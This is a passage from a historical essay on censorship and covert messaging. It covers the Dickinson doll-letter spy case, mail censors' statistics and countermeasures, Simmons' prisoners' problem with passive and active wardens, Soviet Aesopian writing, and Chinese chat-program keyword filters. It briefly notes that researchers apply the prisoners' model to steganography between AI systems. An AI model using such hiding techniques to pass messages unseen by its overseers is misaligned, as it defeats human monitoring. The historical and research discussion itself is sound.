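Specialists sometimes let through letters they had decoded. According to the Taihape Daily Times, a young Cambridge professor who led the British code work in the First World War sometimes marked such a letter "harmless" and sent it on. The German sender, believing the code was safe, kept using it. The report is short and names nobody, but the tactic makes sense. It also means that a spy could not assume his letters were going unread just because they kept arriving.

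### The doll letters

The best-known American case of an open code involved Velvalee Dickinson, who sold antique and foreign dolls to wealthy collectors from a shop on Madison Avenue in New York. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, the case began in February 1942, when censors intercepted a letter to Buenos Aires. The writer, apparently a woman in Portland, Oregon, said she had left three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital" and also mentioned fish nets and balloons. The censors thought the contents unusual and gave the letter to the FBI.

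Four more letters to the same person then came back from Argentina marked "Address Unknown". Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* reports that, according to the government, the Japanese had closed the address without telling Dickinson. The post office returned the letters to the women named on the envelopes as senders. They collected dolls, but they had never seen the letters. The signatures looked like theirs, and the letters contained correct details about their lives.

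Dickinson had copied the signatures from her customers' correspondence. An examiner who checked the sender would have found a real doll collector, so the disguise was good as long as the letters arrived. Once they came back, the FBI had several witnesses who all knew Dickinson. A collector in Colorado Springs named her at once. The collector had been slow to pay for some dolls and thought Dickinson had used her name out of spite.

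Investigators compared the phrases with what the Navy knew about its damaged ships:

| Supposed sender | In the letter | How investigators read it |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, intercepted letter | Three old English dolls in a doll hospital; fish nets; balloons | Three warships in a shipyard; nets against submarines; other coastal defences |
| Springfield, Ohio | A Mr Shaw has been ill but will soon be back at work | The destroyer *Shaw*, damaged at Pearl Harbor, would soon rejoin the fleet |
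| Springfield, same letter | A fisherman with a net, an old woman carrying wood, and a little boy | An aircraft carrier, a battleship with a wooden deck, and a destroyer |
| Colorado Springs | Seven dolls to be made up as a Chinese family | Warships that had just reached San Francisco Bay for repairs |
| Portland, returned letter | A Siamese dancer, "tore in the middle", now repaired; a plain doll being dressed to match | A torpedoed aircraft carrier, now repaired; an ordinary warship being converted into a second carrier |
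| Spokane, Washington | A German doll in a hula skirt, ready by the first week of February | A ship damaged at Pearl Harbor and under repair in Puget Sound |

Some of these readings are much stronger than others. The Springfield letter contained the odd words "Distroyed YOUR", which together sound like "destroyer", in the same sentence as Mr Shaw. The second Portland letter went into the mail a few days after the carrier *Saratoga* left Puget Sound. Reading the old woman's wood as a sign of a battleship is less convincing, because someone who already expects a battleship could interpret almost any doll that way.

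Investigators also had physical evidence against Dickinson that did not depend on interpreting the references to dolls. The Dickinsons had been in each place when a letter was mailed from there. Four of the letters came from typewriters that hotels lent to guests, and the fifth came from Dickinson's own. She was still borrowing money in 1941, but by early 1943 she had a large supply of $100 bills. When FBI agents arrested her at her bank on 21 January 1944, her safe deposit box held about $13,000 that they could trace to Japanese sources. *Mossback's Northwest* (Cascade PBS, 2025) reports that after the arrest the government also consulted Elizebeth Smith Friedman, a codebreaker who had helped convict smugglers during Prohibition.

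A grand jury first indicted Dickinson for breaking the censorship laws, and in May another indictment added a charge of espionage. She pleaded not guilty to all the charges. In July prosecutors dropped the espionage charge, and she pleaded guilty to the censorship violation and promised to tell them what she knew about Japanese intelligence.

Under the bargain, she avoided the risk of an espionage conviction, which in wartime could bring the death penalty, and prosecutors did not have to prove a difficult case. They had no copy of the code, and Smithsonian Magazine describes the evidence for what the dolls meant as circumstantial. As a doll dealer, she also had a good innocent reason to write about dolls. McDaniel writes that the government apparently could not prove she had been in contact with an enemy, since the known letters had not reached anyone. Evading censorship was a crime even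 if the message never arrived, and the judge gave her the maximum sentence for it, ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

After her plea, Dickinson admitted typing the letters and said that the dolls' names stood for aircraft carriers and battleships. She had collected the information by looking at the shipyards and talking to people who lived near them. She claimed that the Japanese naval attaché, Ichiro Yokoyama, had given the code and $25,000 to her husband, who had since died. The FBI found that she knew Yokoyama well and that her husband did not know him. Like Su Shi, she explained her own text to people who had power over her, and she had a motive to blame her dead husband. But her explanation of the dolls fits the dates and the ships, so there is little doubt that the code was real.

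The case is weaker evidence for the value of reading mail than it first appears. By the FBI's account, examiners picked out only one of the five letters. The other four apparently left the country, and the FBI learned of them when they came back because an address had closed. In McDaniel's account, the censors intercepted further letters once they knew the address. In either version, the scheme might have gone unnoticed if the address had stayed open and the first letter had been a little less odd.

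### Ten coded letters in a million

Even excellent examiners would have struggled, because spies' letters were so rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any censor's records. Suppose that 10 letters in 1,000,000 contain a code, and that examiners flag 90 percent of the coded letters but also 1 percent of the harmless ones:

**Coded letters flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9**

**Harmless letters flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000**

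The examiners have done well by both measures, yet only 9 of the 10,009 letters they flagged contain a code, and somebody has to investigate them all. For half of the flagged letters to be coded, examiners could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless letter in 110,000.

Censors can improve the odds by having specialists read the flagged letters again, or by concentrating on suspicious addresses. The next table gives every reader the same accuracy as before. It also assumes that half of the ten coded letters go to a small group of watched addresses, which receive 1,000 letters in all:

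| What the censors read | Letters | Coded | Coded letters flagged | Harmless letters flagged | Share of flagged letters that are coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the mail, once | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The flagged letters, a second time | 10,009 | 9 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Mail to watched addresses only | 1,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 10 | 31% |

The second reading helps a great deal in this calculation, which assumes that the specialist and the examiner make different mistakes. If the same odd phrase misleads both, the improvement is smaller. The watch list does best because coded letters are much more common in the mail it covers, but it misses the five coded letters in the rest of the mail.

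A wrongful flagging rate of about 1 percent is plausible. The unit that read prisoners' mail wrote one report for every sixty-four letters, or 1.6 percent, although most reports concerned scraps of useful information rather than suspected codes. For two months in 1943, the same unit read all the domestic mail of the crew of the *Columbus*, a German liner whose sailors the United States had interned. It produced only two reports and delayed the letters by an average of thirteen days. The sailors complained through the Swiss, and the Office gave up the experiment.

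### Disrupting codes without finding them

Censors could avoid this arithmetic by treating every message as a possible code. An American cable censor could pass a message, delay it, paraphrase it, delete part of it, suppress it, cancel it, return it for correction or refer it to the chief cable censor. Delay and paraphrase were useful even when he had noticed nothing wrong, because news of a ship's departure is little use after the ship has arrived, and a code that depends on exact words fails when someone changes them.

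Postal censors also deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case the number of kisses or the time on the dial meant something, according to Anderson and Petitcolas's *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). The computer scientists Hopper, Langford and von Ahn write that censors often deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random.

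In the most famous story about this practice, a censor changed the message "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" If the story is true, the rewording destroyed the signal and also revealed that there was a code, because it made the recipient ask which code word the sender had used.

Anderson and Petitcolas present this story as a real case involving a telegram. *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) introduces it with "Legend has it" and describes a letter from a soldier to his family instead. Neither version names the censor or the correspondents. Official rules show that censors paraphrased cables, but no primary record of this exchange has been found, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

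Rewording also fails against some codes, which the anecdote doesn't show. It would have ruined the 1914 code, which depended on the position of words in a line, but would have done little to Dickinson's letters. A censor could have changed "I left my three old English dolls at a wonderful doll hospital" to "three antique dolls of mine, from England, are being mended", and a reader in Buenos Aires would still have learned that three warships were in a shipyard. Her code relied on the facts in the letter, so it would have survived any rewording that kept them. An Aesopian hint can survive paraphrase for the same reason.

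To stop codes of this kind, censors banned whole subjects. American rules kept chess games, knitting instructions, students' grades and an infant's scribbles out of international mail, since any of them could carry an arranged signal. Accounts of the bans usually mention crosswords too. "Knight to f3" is a normal thing to write to a chess opponent, and no examiner could tell from the move alone whether it also referred to a convoy. In August 1943, American and British censors jointly banned ordering flowers by cable, because the type, number or colour of the flowers could carry a message.

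Other rules gave senders fewer choices. Ready-made holiday greetings needed special permission. Cables had to include the full names and addresses of both parties. When a censor demanded the surname of a man in London who had signed himself "George", the reply was "George Rex", of Buckingham Palace. Internees had to write on glazed paper that showed any attempt at secret writing, and Fiset judges that it worked better than the chemical tests. Their letters had to fit in twenty-four lines and carried no postage stamp, so nothing could be hidden under one.

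The bans had exceptions because the Allies needed trade. Businesses had to tell their partners when goods would arrive, and they had long used commercial codes to shorten cables. The Office of Censorship therefore authorised nine published codes, which censors could look up in the same books, and required each message to start with a label identifying its code. Some banks could also add "test words" to prove that a message was genuine. These had to be unpredictable to outsiders, so they were the kind of unexplained word that the other rules were meant to eliminate.

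Disruption also inconvenienced everyone whose messages were harmless, or 999,990 of the million senders in the illustration above. It could also reveal to a writer what the censor had noticed, as the marked manuscripts of imperial Russia had done. British censors handled this risk with a printed slip, preserved in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Prisoner of war mail returned by censor*. They asked the sender to rewrite a letter to a prisoner without a passage about an enemy broadcast, and ordered the sender not to tell the prisoner that the letter had been returned. The sender learned what was forbidden, but could not easily discuss a way around it with the prisoner.

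### The prisoners' problem

The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons turned this situation into a formal problem, which he presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. The warden, Willie, lets them exchange messages but reads every one. If he detects a secret message, he puts them in solitary confinement and the plan fails. Encryption alone would give them away, so they have to hide the secret message inside one that looks ordinary.

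Simmons invented the prisoners to illustrate a practical problem in verifying arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union were considering placing sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was supposed to report, for example, how many missiles were present, but not where they were. Each side worried that the other's equipment might send forbidden information hidden in the permitted data. Anderson and Petitcolas describe the prison story as a ruse to interest academics in the problem, which was then classified.

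In the model, a passive warden reads messages and steps in only if he finds something suspicious, while an active warden alters messages whether or not he suspects anything, to destroy whatever may be hidden in them. The examiner who picked out the first doll letter acted as a passive warden, and a cable censor who paraphrased a harmless-looking telegram acted as an active one. The same office could do both, since the terms describe how a censor handles a particular message.

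The model assumes that Willie understands the general method of hiding and that the prisoners' only protection is a secret key they share. By this standard, a hiding method is secure if someone without the key cannot tell an ordinary message from one with a secret inside. This test is stricter than the one Dickinson faced, because her letters only had to avoid seeming odd to a tired examiner.

The model fits Dickinson and Yokoyama because they had agreed on a code in advance, but it does not fit Saltykov-Shchedrin and his readers, who had only common ground. Researchers use the same model to study steganography between AI systems, where both agreed codes and common ground matter.

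Hopper and colleagues later gave the problem a mathematical basis. They call a scheme secret if a warden with realistic computing power cannot tell the two kinds of message apart, and robust if the hidden part survives an active warden's changes. They prove that a scheme can be both, under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the warden can make only limited changes. A warden without such limits can always defeat the scheme by replacing every message or stopping the mail, but then Alice and Bob cannot send each other ordinary messages either.

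## Censorship under communist rule, 1917 to 1991, and its return in Russia

The Soviet government owned the presses, theatres and film studios, so it could have shut literature down altogether. But it wanted people to read Soviet novels and watch Soviet plays, so its officials had to let some work through. Lenin had celebrated the end of Aesopian language in 1905, but within days of taking power in 1917 he issued a decree to close hostile newspapers. In 1922 his government set up Glavlit, the central censorship office, which lasted until 1991.

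### Six stages of approval

In an appendix to his study, Loseff lists six kinds of censorship between a Soviet author and the public, starting with self-censorship. In Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle*, a successful writer starts each new book determined to make no concessions. A few pages in, he finds himself rereading every paragraph as Ermilov, the leading official critic, would read it.

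Next, colleagues at the Writers' Union might discuss the manuscript, sometimes at the author's request, since their recommendation helped with publishers. The publisher's staff came third. Loseff thinks the ordinary editor, who was badly paid and often on the author's side, did 90 percent of the censor's work. Editors constantly said, "They won't let it by."

State publishing committees and culture ministries were the fourth stage, and Glavlit was the fifth. Glavlit's censors worked from a secret, frequently revised list of information that could not appear in print. Other ministries could also demand to see a text that touched on their business. Loseff once needed the fishing ministry's permission for a children's story because the hero's father fished in the North Atlantic. The Communist Party had the final say and had its own people at every earlier stage.

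Glavlit's official job was to keep state secrets out of print, but Loseff notes that it later also had to protect the purity of socialist realism, the approved artistic doctrine. That duty gave censors a reason to object to odd or clumsy writing, whereas the ideal censor in Loseff's formulas ignores it.

The people at the six stages had often had the same schooling and so had the same blind spots, and each could assume that somebody else had checked, as the tsar's officials did with Chernyshevsky's novel. The stages were therefore not independent. If they had been, and each had caught half of all hidden hints, only one hint in 64 would have reached the public. According to a March 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books, the instructions were also so numerous, and changed so often, that nobody could remember them all, and some contradicted each other.

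### What was on a censor's list

The best source on such instructions comes from Poland. In 1977 Tomasz Strzyżewski, a censor in Kraków, smuggled hundreds of pages of his office's rules to Sweden, and an émigré publisher in London printed them as *The Black Book of Polish Censorship*.

Some entries hid bad news, such as figures on the growth of alcoholism. Others withheld facts that readers could use to work out something else. Newspapers could not report how much coffee Poles drank, because a reader might then calculate how much imported coffee the government was selling abroad.

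Polish censors had subtler rules on Katyn. In 1940 the Soviet secret police had shot thousands of captured Polish officers, many of them in the forest there. Moscow blamed the Germans, who reached the area in July 1941. Censors could let a biographer write that a man had died at Katyn, but any date given had to be later than July 1941. An earlier date would have implied, without any forbidden words, that the Soviets had killed him.

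Nekrasov had used the same device when he dated his poem 1861, but the Polish censors had foreseen one inference and written a rule against it. Such rules work well for a subject as well known as Katyn but are much less useful against a hint the censors haven't thought of.

### A massacre in Paris and a book about a scholar

Akhmadulina's "Saint Bartholomew's Night", the poem with the double-edged title, depends on such an unforeseen hint. In it, a baby born close to the massacre of 1572 takes his first breath from air "confiscated" from the dying. Both hangman and victim corrupt the child as he sleeps. According to Loseff, the hidden message is that people born into a society based on coercion and injustice are destined for moral corruption.

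The history made a good screen because Soviet writers were free to attack the massacre. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, the authorities expected them to denounce the Catholic Church. Akhmadulina chose words that evoke the twentieth century. For a cut throat, she used a word that suggests obstruction and whose root Russians also knew from legal language. At the end she exclaims that it was a trifle, just some thirty thousand Huguenots. A Soviet reader could infer that thirty thousand deaths were a trifle compared with the millions who died under Stalin.

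Censors approved two editions of Arkady Belinkov's *Yury Tynyanov*, a scholarly but chatty biography of a Soviet novelist and literary scholar. Its screen was a mass of quotations and archival detail. In one passage, Belinkov quotes an old Soviet encyclopedia entry on the war of 1812, which dismisses the name "Patriotic War" as nationalist and says that Russian peasants fought Napoleon's army to protect their belongings. By the 1960s, officials called the war against Hitler the "Great Patriotic War" and credited its partisans with Soviet patriotism. Belinkov did not need to compare the two wars himself, and a censor who objected to the passage would have been objecting to a Soviet encyclopedia.

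He also insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, the government's favourite novelist, without naming him. He wrote of an "ex-writer" who now policed Russian literature, and called him a "Vendean" and a *drabant*. The Vendée was a region of France that rose against the French Revolution, and "Cossack Vendée" was an expression for the Cossack revolt that Sholokhov's fiction had made famous. A *drabant* was a Cossack officer's orderly. Loseff found neither word in the standard Soviet dictionaries, and the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* did not explain the Cossack expression, so a censor could have looked everything up and still not known who the target was.

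### Loseff's classes of device

Loseff finds that in all these texts the author substitutes one thing for another. The substitute can be a false genre, audience or wording, and Loseff divides these substitutes into fifteen classes.

| Class | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: history | Mikhail Levidov's life of Jonathan Swift | Swift lives through the disappointing aftermath of a revolution |
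| Genre: foreign setting | Andrei Voznesensky's complaint that all newspapers look alike under censorship in Greece | Soviet newspapers looked alike too |
| Genre: fantasy | The Strugatsky brothers' *The Inhabited Island*, whose people live inside a hollow sphere and cannot imagine other worlds | They talk and live like Soviet citizens |
| Genre: animals | Yury Koval's story of a fox who leaves the feeding trough on a fur farm for freedom | "Feeding trough" was slang for a comfortable official job |
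| Genre: unusual event | Fazil Iskander's tale of a campaign to breed a miraculous "goatibex" | It matches Khrushchev's official campaigns in every detail |
| Genre: translation | Vladimir Lifschitz's poems by an invented Englishman, James Clifford | Some of the poems have nothing English about them |
| Audience: specialists | V. Kardin's survey of research on Soviet history | The research he quotes contradicts two founding legends of the state |
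| Audience: children | Viktor Golyavkin's boy poet, whose head "has it great" in sun, in rain and in neither | It parodies cheerful official songs |
| Wording: allegory | Yevgeny Markin's lonely buoy keeper, who warns ships of danger | Sailors call him "Isaich", as Solzhenitsyn's admirers called Solzhenitsyn |
| Wording: parody | Nikolai Glazkov's version of Nekrasov's lines on groaning peasants, now about people queuing | Readers had learned the original at school |
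| Wording: roundabout description | Semyon Lipkin's praise of a small tribe called И, the Russian for "and" | И is also the first letter of "Israel" |
| Wording: omission | Viktor Nekrasov's soldier, who has portraits of Stalin and Jack London; after his death a friend hangs up London's | The reader has to remember the other portrait |
| Wording: quotation | A Leningrad theatre's epigraph, in which Pushkin curses being born in Russia with feeling and talent | The audience applauded before any actor had spoken |
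| Wording: out-of-place detail | Joseph Brodsky's ancient Roman, who prefers to live far from Caesar and snowstorms | Snowstorms suit Moscow better than Rome |
| Wording: absurdity | Golyavkin's five-year-old, who mops docks before anyone has built them | Newspapers constantly praised record-breaking workers |

Any of these can fail if the author makes the hint too obvious. In the Strugatskys' novel *The Ugly Swans*, a crowd of parents shouts outside a gate in everyday Russian, including swearing and a Jewish mother calling "Munichka, my baby!" Only a few words, such as "burgomaster" and "legionnaires", suggest another country. When Loseff was writing, the novel had been published only abroad.

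Officials also learned to distrust whole categories of work. The State Committee on Cinematography forbade studios to accept scripts with historical or fantastic plots without special permission. Wartime censors had used the same approach when they banned chess games from the mail. This approach works even when the censor can't decode hidden messages, but it also blocks harmless historical films.

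Readers became just as suspicious. In 1981 an issue of the Leningrad magazine *Aurora* opened by celebrating Leonid Brezhnev's 75th birthday. A satirical story starting on page 75 described an old hack who "lives on and has no plans to die". Readers took the page number as a sign that the story was about Brezhnev. The editor was a Party loyalist, and Loseff thinks the hint came from readers' habit of looking for hints.

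### Fooled or complicit?

Loseff usually assumes that a hint got into print because the censor missed it, often with no evidence except that the text was published. But a censor might have understood the insult to Sholokhov and enjoyed it. The essay in The New York Review of Books mentions that writers could sometimes exploit a censor's wish to spite someone or his dislike of his job. It also suggests, without documents to prove it, that the authorities had studied all the tricks long before and tolerated them within limits, as a safety valve.

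Some officials were certainly fooled, or at least careless. In 1976 *Aurora* printed a poem by Nina Korolyova that mourned the last empress and her child, whom the Bolsheviks had shot. The authorities then sacked all the magazine's top editors, which they would be very unlikely to do if they had planned the publication.

Better evidence of complicity comes from East Germany. Robert Darnton interviewed two censors there in 1990 and later read their office's files. They described their work largely as bargaining, with authors and editors on one side and suspicious Party officials on the other. Authors bargained too, and some planted an obvious provocation, known as a "green elephant", so that the censor would cut it and overlook something subtler. Christa Wolf was famous enough to insist that dots mark the passages censors cut from *Kassandra*, and readers copied the missing lines from the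 West German edition. Censors who have just lost their jobs have good reason to present themselves as friends of literature, but the dots in the printed book show that in this case they had agreed to mark their own cuts.

A third possibility is that an official understood a hint but could not safely object. After a Siberian magazine printed part of the Strugatskys' *The Snail on a Slope*, a provincial critic complained that the authors named no country but made it "crystal clear whom they mean". He described the society in the book as a place of fear, sycophancy and pointless work. A writer in *Novy mir*, Moscow's leading liberal monthly, replied that the critic must have a very nice opinion of the society around him, implying that he had recognised it in that description.

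Because many people handled each text, all of these explanations can be true of the same book. An editor may have helped the author, a Glavlit official may have missed the hidden meaning, and a Party secretary may have been furious when he finally read it.

The state may also have taught readers to understand Aesopian language. Klumbys (2016), in *Ezopo kalbos prielaidos ir formavimasis sovietinėje Lietuvoje*, found little sign of Aesopian writing in Lithuania before the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. The tsars had banned the Lithuanian press for almost half of the previous century, so authors published illegally and could write openly. Between the world wars, censorship was mild enough to allow fairly open criticism. A 1929 newspaper sketch mocked a King Ananuila of "Auganistan", who was plainly President Antanas Smetona.

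Coded writing flourished in Lithuania only from the 1960s. Klumbys argues that Stalin's officials had prepared the way by teaching people to search every text for hidden hostile meanings. Once people had this habit, they could apply it to any text, including those written by opponents of the government. The idea explains the timing well, but the evidence is indirect, because memoirs contain almost nothing about how Lithuanians read between the lines under Stalin.

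### The dismissal of Hai Rui

In China, the most damaging search for a hidden meaning began with Mao Zedong's own circle. In 1959 Mao praised Hai Rui, a sixteenth-century official who had criticised an emperor, as an example to others. One of Mao's secretaries encouraged Wu Han, a historian and deputy mayor of Beijing, to write about Hai Rui. Wu's play *Hai Rui Dismissed from Office* opened in 1961. Its hero makes powerful families return land they have taken from peasants, condemns a retired minister's son to death, and loses his post.

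On 10 November 1965, a Shanghai newspaper published a long attack on the play, written by a young critic named Yao Wenyuan. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, had secretly arranged the article, and Mao had gone over drafts. Yao argued that the return of land in the play stood for recent demands to break up collective farming. In December Mao offered a more dangerous interpretation, saying that the crucial point was Hai Rui's dismissal. In 1959 Mao had dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that caused a catastrophic famine. On this reading, Hai Rui represented Peng and the emperor who dismissed him represented Mao.

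The dates partly support Wu. He published his first essay on Hai Rui in June 1959, a few weeks before Peng spoke out, so the project cannot have begun as a defence of Peng. But he wrote the play after Peng's fall and added "dismissed from office" to the title at a friend's suggestion. He may have had Peng in mind by then. His accusers decided Wu was guilty before they agreed on what he had meant.

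Mao pointed out the resemblance himself, which Phaedrus had counted on powerful men being too embarrassed to do. The campaign against Wu spread to his superiors in the Beijing government and helped start the Cultural Revolution, a decade of purges and mass violence. Wu died in prison in 1969.

### Did censorship make literature better?

Loseff meant the title of his book, *On the Beneficence of Censorship*, partly in earnest. He argues that writers who have to avoid the censor produce richer, more suggestive texts, and he compares them to deer that need wolves to stay fit. He quotes Brodsky, who thought that the official language gave a writer an extraordinary advantage by showing him exactly how not to write. The need to evade the censor also pushed writers towards metaphor.

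Solzhenitsyn objected on moral grounds, asking people in his 1974 essay "Live Not by Lies" never to write, sign or print a phrase that they thought distorted the truth. Aesopian writers could rarely keep to this, because they usually had to surround the hidden part with approved material. The essay in The New York Review of Books describes writers who became so good at producing this protective material that their books contained practically nothing else. It also mentions a maker of antireligious films who swore that he was trying to draw attention to Christian values.

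Solzhenitsyn himself had softened *The First Circle* in the hope of Soviet publication. In the full version, a diplomat telephones the American embassy to warn that Soviet agents are about to obtain atomic secrets. In the milder version, the diplomat warns a doctor not to give a new drug to foreign colleagues. Soviet publishers still did not print the novel, and readers abroad received the milder version in 1968, before the full one.

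Some of the damage censorship did to existing books can be measured, though nobody can count the books it kept people from writing. According to Loseff, the Soviet edition of Iskander's novel *Sandro of Chegem* contained no more than 30 percent of the text. He is delighted that it kept a scene in which donkeys in Abkhazia stagger under enormously fat pigs, an allegory of Russian rule, but one funny scene doesn't make up for the loss of more than two-thirds of the novel.

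A fairer test would compare work written to get past the censor with work written without much regard for him. Mikhail Bulgakov never published *The Master and Margarita* in his lifetime, and the secret police confiscated Vasily Grossman's *Life and Fate* in 1961. Anna Akhmatova's friends memorised *Requiem*, her cycle of poems about Stalin's terror, because it was too dangerous to keep on paper. None of these works owed its force to getting past Glavlit. Brodsky could reply that these writers also developed their style in opposition to official language, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. But it does put the burden of proof on Loseff.

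The benefit Loseff describes is smaller than his title suggests. He thinks Aesopian literature told people almost nothing new. Readers who recognised "Isaich" in Markin's poem already admired Solzhenitsyn. They got a feeling of victory over authority, and Loseff compares them to a circus audience watching a tightrope walker. The 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books takes a harsher view of this pleasure. In its account, art shrinks to "a wink, a grimace, a jab", minor writers become famous for getting something past the censor, and everyone who takes part accepts in advance that the censor is there to stay.

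Loseff probably goes too far in saying that these works carried no information. Mikhail Romm made his film *Ordinary Fascism* from German newsreels of parades, sports events and official art. According to the same essay, the footage looked so ordinary that Soviet viewers left the cinema shaken, mainly by the blindness of the censors who had let the film through. That reaction fits Loseff's account, in which the pleasure lies in beating the censor. But to be amazed at the censors, viewers first had to see the resemblance to Soviet life, and many may never have compared the two countries so closely before.

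### *Paradyzja* and phrases that work once

*Paradyzja* (1984), a science fiction novel by the Polish writer Janusz Zajdel, is about a colony whose inhabitants believe they live on a space station. Cameras and microphones follow them everywhere, and computers with perfect memories analyse most of what they say. To talk freely, they use a coded language called Koalang, whose name comes from the Polish words for "associative" and "allusive". In Koalang, "I dreamt about blue angels last night" means the police came to visit.

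The computers learn, so speakers should not reuse a metaphor in the same context. Unlike "shah" for "tsar", a phrase that nobody repeats never acquires a fixed meaning for the computers to store.

The rule also makes conversation harder, because the listener can't look the phrase up either and has to work it out from the situation and from what the speakers know about each other. Koalang would therefore work best between friends. It would fail against a computer that had as much information about the speakers as they had about each other, but Zajdel's computers can't interpret metaphors.

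Zajdel's novel is itself an example of Loseff's fantasy class, since its space station depicts surveillance that Polish readers in 1984 knew from their own lives. A Polish youth magazine later printed rock lyrics in a column called "KOALANG", a name borrowed from the novel, to hint that the songs had a second meaning.

### Russia since 2022

A Soviet law of 1990 abolished censorship of the press, and the Russian constitution of 1993 forbids it. Russia has no new Glavlit, but *Między cenzurą a subwersją* (Syska, 2026) describes a dispersed censorship that relies on harsh laws, selective prosecution and denunciations by "patriotic" activists. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, the government made it a crime to discredit the army, and officials wanted people to call the war a "special operation". *Endless February* (Russian Life, 2023) cites figures from OVD-Info, a human rights group,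 of about 20,000 arrests, 5,600 administrative cases and 420 criminal cases up to January 2023.

Russians soon found substitutes. "Since February" came to mean "since the war began". In August 2022 a Moscow gallery opened a show called "Black Calendar", with paintings of ghostly figures fighting and sheltering among barbed wire. All the paintings were dated 2022, but the gallery stressed that the artist had begun the series in 2020, on a trip to the North Pole. The curator wrote about nomads struggling with the climate. Russian Life, using Loseff's terms, calls these explanations the screen and the title the marker, because the title suggested a calendar stuck in February.

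Some hints were barely disguised. One flier announced a lost dog named Mir, the Russian word for "peace". The anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova calls this language "meta-Aesopian". She told Russian Life that its purpose is to show that censorship exists, because an author who writes in obvious code demonstrates that he cannot speak openly. For this purpose, it doesn't matter if the police understand the message. But police arrested Darya Ivanova for putting up such fliers, beat her at the station and charged her with disparaging the armed forces.

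Longer works disguise their subject more heavily. Asya Demishkevich's play *Once a Boy, Twice a Boy* (2023) borrows the form of a folk tale. A wicked stepmother sends thirteen-year-old Andrei to the army, where unseen commanders order the recruits to make up stories about war. Recruits receive a rifle and a ration for each story, and anyone who refuses will be shot. One recruit tells of a basketball player who goes to war and finds a woman's body with red fingernails in a captured town. Syska connects this image with a photograph, seen around the world in April 2022, of the hand of a woman killed in Bucha, near Kyiv.

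The commanders in the play are poor censors. They accept stories full of guilt and horror because the recruits obey the order and keep to the expected form. They reject two openly provocative stories. One, by Andrei, is a few sentences about a northern ruler who would rather destroy the world with nuclear weapons than lose a war against his neighbour. The commanders complain that it does not reflect "our traditional values" and have Andrei tied to a tree in the forest overnight.

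The play first appeared in the online library of a drama festival that had moved abroad and openly opposed the war. Demishkevich stayed in Russia, turned it into a short novel and published it with a popular Moscow publisher in early 2024. Reviewers called the book antiwar in print, so the fairy tale hid little, but it may have given officials an excuse to leave the book alone. In interviews Demishkevich is more careful than in the play, and presents the novel as a modern fairy tale about growing up and overcoming fear. She has reason to be careful, since the director Yevgenia Berkovich and the playwright Svetlana Petriychuk have been in custody since May 2023 because of a play. Syska reports that the accusations against them included spreading "radical feminism".

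In 2024 a Moscow publisher also brought out Loseff's study in Russian for the first time, forty years after the English edition. Arkhipova, whom the government had by then listed as a "foreign agent", found the manuscript and wrote the introduction. She values coded language mainly because it lets people discover that they are not alone, when propaganda tells them everyone around them thinks differently.

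The only review the publisher reprinted on its website was hostile. In it, the journalist Igor Gulin argued that the Soviet system only gained from Aesopian language, because it gave moderate discontent an outlet and officials could control it by quietly changing the unwritten rules. He called it a game between "clever conformists on both sides". Syska points out that Gulin was still living and publishing in Russia at the time. He wrote only about the Soviet Union and left readers to make the comparison with the present.

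## Keyword lists and substitute words on the internet, 1990s to 2026

A Soviet author's work went through six stages of human review before it reached the public. Internet companies could not review every message that closely, so from the 1990s they often used a program to screen messages first.

### How a keyword filter fails

The simplest such program is a keyword filter. An employee writes a list of forbidden words and phrases, and the program compares each new message with the list. If it finds a listed string of characters anywhere in the message, it takes a fixed action, regardless of the rest of the text. It may refuse the message, hold it for a human reader or send a copy to the company.

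A filter of this kind misses a forbidden idea whenever the writer uses a string that isn't on the list. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) gives the example of Chinese players of the online game World of Warcraft, who wrote "eye field" for "freedom". The phrase is nonsense, but its two characters look almost the same as the two in the Chinese word for freedom.

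The filter also blocks harmless text that contains a listed string. In 1996 the American internet provider AOL would not let residents of the English town of Scunthorpe register, because its filter found an obscene word in the town's name.

The operator can add each new variant to the list, but this also blocks messages that use the string innocently. Hardly anyone writes "eye field" except as a substitute, so banning it blocks almost no innocent messages. Banning an ordinary expression such as "river crab", the substitute for "harmonize", blocks more. Common expressions are therefore better for evading a filter, though readers are also less likely to notice anything odd about them.

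### Lists recovered from two chat programs

Researchers usually study a filter by sending it words and seeing which ones it blocks, so they find only the words they thought to try. In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2013) obtained complete lists of blocked words from TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, and Sina UC, a smaller program. Both programs filtered messages on the user's own computer, so they had to download the lists, which were encrypted.

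The researchers worked out how to decrypt the keyword lists. They already knew that one version of TOM-Skype censored the word "fuck", so they deleted half of its encrypted list at a time until they found the line that contained the word. They then altered that line bit by bit until they understood the encryption.

They collected 88 lists over 21 months, until January 2013. The lists contained 4,256 different keywords, and only 138 of them, or 3.2 percent, appeared in both companies' lists. If the government had handed out a master list, the overlap should have been much larger. The companies apparently received general instructions and chose the words themselves. They had reason to be strict. According to *Missing Links* (2023) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies internet censorship, the government can fine a company or revoke its licence if it thinks the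 company controls its users badly.

Some keywords were precise, such as the street address of a planned protest. Others, such as "Internet" and "Chinese person", were too broad to have been much use on their own. These were on a TOM-Skype surveillance list. The program delivered messages containing words on that list but sent a copy to the company, and most versions also sent the sender's name.

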